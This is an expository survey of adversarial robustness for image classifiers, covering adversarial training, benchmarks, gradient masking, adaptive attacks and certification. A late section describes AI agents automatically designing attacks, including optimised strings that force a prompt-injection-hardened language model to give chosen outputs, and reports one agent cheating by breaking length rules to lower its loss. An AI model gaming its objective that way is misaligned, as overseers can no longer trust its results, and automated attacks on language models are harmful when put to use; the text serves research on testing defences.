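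TRADES can lose more clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) than it gains in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and with TRADES. PGD training gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES gave 79.67% and 47.62%. TRADES therefore lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 points of robustness. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, TRADES was slightly worse on both measures.

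### The record

These are some of the entries on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The TRADES entry used a very slightly smaller limit.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry on RobustBench dates from 2024, as do the newest entries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured. An add-on to the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but is ranked second because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

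ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and the usual perturbation limit is half as big, at 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on 5,000 test images, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Their network has a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then finished with a short stage on larger images with a three-step attack. In tests on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered robustness by about two points. Without the final stage, that network's robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

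### How far scaling can go

CIFAR-10 is a simple problem by modern standards, and ordinary classifiers solve it almost perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy on it is so much lower simply because nobody has trained at a large enough scale.

They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, from poor to very good, and each network saw almost every image only once. Altogether they ran 233 combinations of network and dataset. They then fitted formulas for the loss, the simplest of which is

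L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain if both the network and the dataset were infinitely large. In the full version, B and E depend on how realistic the images are.

According to the formulas, the best way to use extra computation, given good synthetic images, is to grow the network and the dataset at about the same rate, and the previous record holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for that 267-million-weight network. A much bigger run, with 300 million synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the 73.71%.

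Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end 2024 graphics processors.

That is about a billion times the computation of the record run, and an extrapolation that large could easily be wrong. The fit also covers only one family of networks and one training recipe. It is good evidence that scaling up the same method won't solve the problem, but much weaker evidence about what a better method could do. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) examines using the computation after training, by having a model reason for longer before it answers. Earlier researchers found that this helps against various attacks but loses its effect against altered images, even when the alterations are fairly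 weak. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* suggests that starting from a more robust model may restore the benefit.

### People on the same test

The record network got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label those images, and the three people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. If the people and GPT-4 had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the people's average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

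So the estimate that a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels is the average error of three people. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter rule, counting an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest were unrecognisable.

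The invalid images make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain the gap between networks and people, which is 17 points with or without them. When they are excluded, the record network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. RobustBench can't just delete the 727 images, because an attack on a different network would alter the pictures differently and make other ones invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that check whether the label still fits the altered image.

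The match between the 90% plateau and people's score of 90.46% may be partly luck. The images were built to fool one network that scored 73.71%, and an attack on a network close to the plateau would have to make different images.

A network that did reach 90% might still not classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree about its label. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures generated using it, while the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

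None of the four classifiers agreed with people more often than the others. Their average had to be 50%, because each picture makes two classifiers give opposite answers and a person can agree with only one of them. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pictures designed to make classifiers disagree aren't typical, but they show that a classifier can resist small pixel changes without drawing the line between categories where people do.

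### Why robustness costs accuracy

On RobustBench, the leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the leader is far larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Many of the CIFAR matches were approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 and the others barely change.

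Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. For example, a classifier might have to predict labels of +1 or −1. One feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are nearly pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction. Averaging these weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn the mean of 0.03 into −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. That shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker.

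No classifier can maximise both clean and robust accuracy on this kind of problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy on it has at most 1.9% robust accuracy.

This argument may not apply to photographs. It requires weak features that an attacker can reverse and that carry information available nowhere else. People label ordinary photographs well and still label about 90% of the attacked ones correctly, so it is possible to be fairly good at both. The best networks have also improved on both measures since Mądry and colleagues' result, so their network was not at a hard limit.

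Some of the drop in clean accuracy seems to come from the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues identified the training images on which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the model's prediction. Using a weaker attack on these images during training made almost no difference to robustness and, at the right strength, improved clean accuracy. The method they built on this, which also adds a term to the loss function, gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy over PGD training on the small CIFAR-10 network. These gains are small next to Bunzel's gaps.

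### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, even when some classifier is both. In their model, each input is the label times a fixed vector, plus random noise. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

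The dual-norm formula explains why. Suppose there are a million features, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the label, with noise of standard deviation 10. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a new input these random errors largely cancel, and the score is about 1,000,000 plus or minus 100,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, in which the errors don't cancel. The absolute weights average about 8, so the score drops by about 4,000,000 and the attack always works. Averaging 100 examples cuts the standard deviation of the noise in the weights to 1. The drop shrinks to about 580,000, and the attack nearly always fails.

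The extra data doesn't need human labels. In the same model, a classifier trained on the few labelled examples can label the rest, and Wang, Ye and colleagues proved that this closes the gap. Results on real images are consistent with this. On RobustBench, a 2020 network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images has 57.14% robust accuracy, while a 2023 network of the same design trained with 50 million synthetic images has 70.69%. Other parts of the recipe changed too, so the data may not account for the whole gain, but no other single change on the list produces one nearly as large.

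### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data also causes problems during training. Adversarially trained networks often lose test accuracy when they train for a long time, whereas ordinary networks usually lose little. This problem is called robust overfitting. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a network trained with ten-step PGD reaches its best robust test accuracy just after epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops, and then gets steadily worse.

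The decline has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to beat a weak attack but fails against PGD even on its training images. In robust overfitting, the attack is strong and the network keeps improving against it on the training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to new images.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 work on the problem has a RobustBench entry at 53.42%, just above TRADES at 53.08%, though on a wider network. Some of the progress credited to better loss functions may therefore come from stopping at the right time. Early stopping requires a separate set of images for deciding when to stop, because using the test set for this inflates the result. Large synthetic datasets instead address the cause, since a network that sees each image only once has little chance to memorise it.

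### The attacker's loss

Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a zero-sum game in which the trainer minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues objected in 2023 that this gives the attacker the wrong goal. Mitchell (2023), in *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems*, reports that Cevher, one of the researchers, called the zero-sum idea flawed.

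The trainer and the attacker both use cross-entropy because the number of errors gives no useful gradient. Minimising cross-entropy is sound for the trainer, but an attacker who maximises it can choose an input that the model answers correctly with a high loss over one that it answers wrongly with a lower loss.

The BETA method gives the attacker and the trainer different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker searches for the change to the image that most raises that label's score relative to the correct label's, then keeps the most successful of these changes. The trainer lowers the cross-entropy on the changed image. This takes nine searches per image with ten classes, and would take 999 with ImageNet's thousand.

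The objection doesn't apply when there are only two labels, because cross-entropy then rises exactly as the margin falls. With more labels it is mathematically correct, but it is unclear how much it matters. BETA about matches AutoAttack as an attack, and training with it reached robustness comparable to the standard methods, without robust overfitting. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) tested another replacement loss, which beat TRADES by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack in every setting, and by 1.12 points with a large network on CIFAR-100. Improvements of about a point are worth having, but the record network used TRADES, and most of its advantage came from data and scale.

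The flaw would do more harm in testing, where an attack that optimises the wrong objective makes a model look more robust than it is. Evaluators mostly avoid this already by using AutoAttack, which includes attacks that target the margin between labels.

### What the trained network guarantees

The record figure means that, for 7,371 of 10,000 test images, the attacks tried so far within 8/255 per pixel did not produce a wrong answer. A successful change that nobody has found may exist for any of those images, so the true figure for that test set is at most 73.71%. By its own description, RobustBench mostly covers empirical robustness of this kind, and it invites people to submit stronger attacks. As a result, some entries have fallen a long way, one from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. The RobustBench figure for the CIFAR-100 leader fell only from 42.67% to 42.66% after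 a newer attack.

A new network's robustness to attacks outside the set it was trained against has to be measured, because it can't be predicted from the training procedure. The results can be better than expected. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against limits on the change to each pixel, yet it classified 46.7% of images correctly under a limit on the sum of the changes, about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained that way. The CIFAR-10 models in the previous section fell to 0% against an attack of that type.

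Robust accuracy is also an average over test images that the attacker didn't choose. An attacker who can pick which image to alter, or wait for a suitable one, needs only one of the 2,629 on which the model fails.

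## How adaptive attacks test a claim of robustness

A weak attack can make any model look robust, so researchers test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design to break that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires the attack to be designed after the defence is completely specified, with no limits except the threat model. If the defence then changes, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

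### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that no method does. Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can't show this, because the defence may block every attack on the list and fail against the next one someone tries.

The same reasoning applies to how testers should combine their results. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who tries both fools the model on all 100. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the most successful attack for each image. They also reject limits on the attacker's computation. If an attack works equally well on two defences but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, the defence that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

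According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), cryptographers call a defence robust only if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must stay secure even when those attackers know everything about it except the key. A good cipher does so because there are far too many keys to try and a nearly correct key is useless.

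An image classifier usually has no key. The closest equivalent is randomness that the defender draws afresh for every input. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking over more of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Randomness is a poor substitute for a key because the classifier must give the right answer for nearly every draw, so the draws have a lot in common that an attacker can exploit.

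### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding is a simple example. The three-input classifier has weights (2, −1, 3) and receives the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), and an attacker can move each number by 0.1. If the defender rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying, the input becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which scores 0.75, so the answer is "obstacle".

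PGD computes how the score responds to a tiny change in the input. Moving 0.2 to 0.201 doesn't change the score, because both round to 0.25, and the same is true of the other two numbers. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attack never leaves its starting point. A careless tester would report perfect robustness.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can treat it as if it did nothing, but only when computing the gradient. The gradient is then just the list of weights. With steps of 0.05, the attack goes as follows:

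1. The input moves to (0.15, 0.55, 0.15). This still rounds to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so the score stays at 0.75.
2. The input moves to (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), which rounds to (0, 0.5, 0). The score is −0.5 and the answer is "clear road".

The same change lowers the score by 1.25 with the rounding and by 0.6 without it, so the defence makes this attack more damaging.

Athalye and colleagues named the technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards and uses a smooth substitute only on the backward pass, to compute the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Attacks that used the substitute in both directions were much less effective or failed completely.

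"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The encoding jumps from one level to the next, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the paper used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to replace each jump with a ramp. This reduced the network's accuracy under attack from a reported 50% to 0%. The accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained that version on an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

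There had been a warning sign. Images built to fool a different network reduced the 80% figure to 67%. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
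- Some images survive even when the attacker can change them without limit.

### Two surveys of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The two that held up both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other defence kept 15%, close to the 16% claimed for it, at a perturbation limit about half as large.

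By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. The first four rows of the table below come from the 2018 survey and the others from the 2020 survey.

| Defence | Accuracy reported | Accuracy after adaptive attack |
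|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images towards more typical ones) | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends each input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |

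The limit was about 8/255 per pixel in every row except the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01 (about 2.6/255). The network underneath mixup inference already scored 42.5% without the defence, so the score with mixup inference does not show that the defence partly worked.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to differ in their predictions for the wrong labels, without new techniques. Its designers had tested it with attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced its accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack from other starting points and adding a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

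Other defences, such as k-winners-take-all networks, took more thought to attack. These networks keep only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Adding this defence to adversarial training left the network with almost no robustness, because the attack used in training had also relied on misleading gradients.

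Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the scores for each label changed. This can expose standard attacks because some produce images that the network is unusually confident about, and others produce images so close to the boundary between two labels that noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught only 10% to 17% of these altered images, and none after the attackers also accounted for the noise.

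No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### What AutoAttack catches and misses

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, automates part of this testing. It has no settings that a tester could choose badly, and it counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which guards against mistakes like the one in the diverse ensemble's tests. One maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the gap between the scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack still works on networks with extreme scores. Tramèr and colleagues found a network whose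 top score was near 0 and whose other scores were near −200, which makes cross-entropy very hard to optimise.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and can succeed where increasing the loss fails. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Because it uses no gradients, it can detect gradient masking. Against the rounded classifier, the three gradient attacks would stall, but random changes of 0.1 would soon reach (0.1, 0.6, 0.1).

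Talluri reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found robust accuracy lower than claimed, often by more than 10 points.

AutoAttack is also a fixed list, and the entries that later fell on RobustBench show what it misses. The one that dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% was a k-winners-take-all network, and the drop took only one more run of the cross-entropy attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack. Both attacks are already part of AutoAttack, so the extra attempts made the difference. (The 0.16% in the table is for a different network.)

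MeanSparse, the add-on whose accuracy on the leading network fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, removes small variations in a network's internal values around their average. Like rounding, this creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. The attack that lowered the figure used BPDA. On another network, the add-on appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the tailored attack reduced it to 68.94%. Both results were below the figure for the same network without the add-on, so the add-on probably seemed to help because the flat regions made AutoAttack less effective.

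Some tailored attacks work without better gradients. The defence that fell from 71.28% to 64.20% was an existing robust network with an added component based on differential equations. Testers made adversarial examples for the original network and tried them on the defended one.

Newer ensembles address some of these gaps. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, start with a large pool of attacks, each searching for the smallest successful change to an image. This gives the robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change instead of only one. An algorithm then divides a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks, giving more to those that add the most. They compared their ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences, scoring each by how close it came to the best result of the whole pool. For limits on straight-line distance, an ensemble with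 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For limits on each pixel, the new ensembles matched or beat it on at most 10.

Changing the limit on straight-line distance also moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. But a perfect score from their method means only that no attack in the pool did better, and an adaptive attack on a new defence may not resemble any of those attacks.

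### Attacks outside the trained set

All of these tests stayed within the perturbation set the defender chose. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may do badly against large changes to a few pixels, as the earlier drop to 0% showed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice but lists its failure to transfer between threat models among its main weaknesses.

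Rotating a picture by a few degrees hardly changes it for a person, but it can change a black pixel at the edge of an object to white, which is far outside a limit of 8/255. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2019 that small rotations and shifts fool image classifiers, and that training against small pixel changes does not reliably prevent this. Gradient attacks were poor at finding the worst rotation. Trying a grid of angles and shifts worked better, and is practical because the attacker has only three numbers to choose.

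MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that every model did worse than random guessing under the worst of these attacks, even where the average across attacks had improved. This shows that a good average can hide a kind of attack that nearly always works, although the worst case depends on how strong the strongest settings are, and weaker attacks may still fail. In Talluri's own tests of leading models, the gap between average and worst-case robustness was 23.5 points.

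Training on several perturbation sets makes a network more robust to attacks from those sets. One method, from the 2019 work on unions of perturbation sets, computes the attacker's best next step under each kind of limit and uses the most damaging one. This is better than training on one kind alone, but the network has to divide its capacity among them. Dai and colleagues later trained networks on a sequence of attacks, with over 100 combinations, so that they would learn to resist new attacks without losing resistance to earlier ones. Talluri notes that this improved retention but doesn't guarantee robustness to kinds of attack absent from training.

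### AI models that write the attacks

Until recently, a good adaptive attack required an expert who could read the defence's code and work out why existing attacks failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. An AI agent is given 1,000 images and the code of a published image defence, and must write a program that attacks the defence by altering the images within the usual limit. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

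The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 87% and 37%. The rule for counting a defence as broken is lenient to defenders. A defence with 88% clean accuracy that claimed 80% robust accuracy and fell to 45% under attack would not count as broken, although its claim would be false.

An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* shows where the agents failed. The best agent on real code ran 31 of the 51 defences in a usable form, got usable gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent sometimes took steps in a useless direction and never found the fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.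 Language models have become much better at programming since these tests, so current models would probably succeed more often.

In later projects, agents invent general attack methods. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model designed attacks on systems that learn new categories from a few examples. These attacks beat expert-designed ones when both used the same amount of computation.

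Attacks on language models were harder to automate. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* broke twelve language-model defences, but described existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than human experts. *Claudini* (2026) reports a large improvement for white-box attacks. Its AI agents started with 33 published methods for finding a short string of text that forces a model to give a chosen output. They repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next. They developed these methods on three small models with random target outputs. The best ones then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection. The best older method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded 82% of the time.

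Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. When the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one older method, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. One agent ran out of real improvements and began to cheat, for example by making the string longer than the rules allowed. This lowered its training loss but didn't improve its results on the held-out tests.

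Automated attackers can also adapt during an attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios. They succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds and could see earlier responses. Some of that increase may come from having more attempts. Three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, which is another reason not to rely on a single attacker.

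*Claudini* argues that surviving automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum requirement for any new defence. This seems right, since the attacks take few resources to run and a successful one refutes the claim of robustness, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the agent may only have struggled with the code. The 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated no longer holds in general, although agents still failed to break most of the real image defences in 2025.

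Older claims of robustness that rest only on standard attacks now deserve little confidence until someone tries an adaptive attack, which will be difficult for many of them. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with published code but could run the defences from only 46. Adversarial training has a much better record. After years of stronger attacks, the measured accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network has fallen only from 47% to 44.04%.

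## Certificates that no allowed change alters the answer

A certificate for an input is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's answer. The model's true robust accuracy is unknown, but it is at least the certified accuracy, since some inputs may be safe without a proof, and at most the accuracy under attack, since the attack may have missed some errors.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for one small network design, trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways. With a training method meant to make proofs easier and changes limited to 2/255 per pixel, certified accuracy was 64.41% and accuracy under attack was 67.69%, so the true robust accuracy lies between them. After PGD training, accuracy under attack was higher, at 72.41%, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for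 each. That network's true robust accuracy is probably close to 72%, given how well adversarial training has held up, though this has not been proved.

A model can therefore be robust without being certifiable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can also be easy to certify but not robust. A linear classifier with small margins, for example, is trivial to certify, but the certificates cover only tiny changes.

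### Interval bounds

The simplest way to certify a network is to replace every input with a range and pass the ranges through the layers. A linear layer transforms the centre of each range as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights. For the three-input classifier with ε = 0.1, this gives a score range of 0.5 ± 0.6, which is exact. A ReLU raises any endpoint below zero to zero.

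Mao and colleagues use the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. These bounds prove, without a search over inputs, that y is never negative.

Interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they vary together. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it subtracts the largest x from the smallest and the smallest from the largest. This happens often in networks, because many units in a layer depend on the same pixel and the next layer subtracts some of them from others. The error grows exponentially with depth, so for an ordinary deep network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

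Linear bounds keep the inputs in the formula so that terms containing them can cancel. One example is the score 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds show only that the score is at least −0.5. On this range, ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and can't change sign.

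### Checking every case

A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Most use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases that quickly computed bounds can settle. In the last example, the verifier could treat positive and negative x separately. In each case, one ReLU is zero and the other passes its input through unchanged, so even plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 on the score.

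A network with 50 ReLUs that could each be active or inactive has up to 2⁵⁰ cases to check, about a quadrillion. Quickly computed bounds usually settle most branches early, but verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time scored zero.

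Even the winner takes a lot of computing time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used it to check small CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Checking the networks from a single training method took 1,311 hours. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged. This is feasible in a laboratory, but 100 seconds is too long for checking a camera image in a moving car.

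### Training networks that are easy to certify

Certified training is meant to produce networks for which bounds that take little compute are tight enough to certify their answers. PGD training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst change. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training instead uses an upper bound on that loss, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow. If this bound is low enough for an image, the image already has a certificate.

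The overestimate pushes the network to be simpler than it needs to be, which reduces accuracy. Two newer methods soften it:

- **SABR** runs a PGD attack to find a bad point in the perturbation set, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around that point.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

Neither loss is a true upper bound any more, so a verifier has to supply the proof after training. Surprisingly, replacing interval bounds with tighter ones during training often produces worse networks. Researchers attribute this to the loss surface becoming less smooth and harder to optimise.

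These are some of Mao and colleagues' results. All the networks have the same design, and the limits apply to each pixel. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
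| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | about 0% | 33.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 28.49% |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points below its accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.6 points, and any larger gain has to come from training. There is plenty of room for improvement. A better adversarial training method gave the same network 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% under attack, and the much larger network at the top of RobustBench has 93.68% and 73.71% at the same limit.

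Certified training works better on handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, IBP training gave 98.54% clean accuracy and 93.80% certified accuracy. PGD training gave 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under attack, so getting the proof lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

Kaulen and colleagues suspected that poor tuning had distorted earlier comparisons, so they tuned each method automatically and compared the methods across the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved from its original 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy to 81.96% and 64.11%. At 8/255, progress among methods based on interval bounds had stalled. Plain IBP, which dates from 2018, reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy, and the newer methods in the comparison reached about the same certified accuracy.

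Many researchers in this field, including Mao and colleagues, choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so their results would be comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning. The results were almost always worse, so the published figures, including those in the table, are probably somewhat too high.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

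A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. Distance here is straight-line distance over all the pixels together. If a network's scores have a known constant L, the margin between the top two scores gives a certificate:

safe radius = margin / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 0.7 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.49. The formula divides by √2 because the attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. If the scores move a Euclidean distance of 1, the most damaging change lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by about 0.71 each, which narrows the gap by about 1.41.

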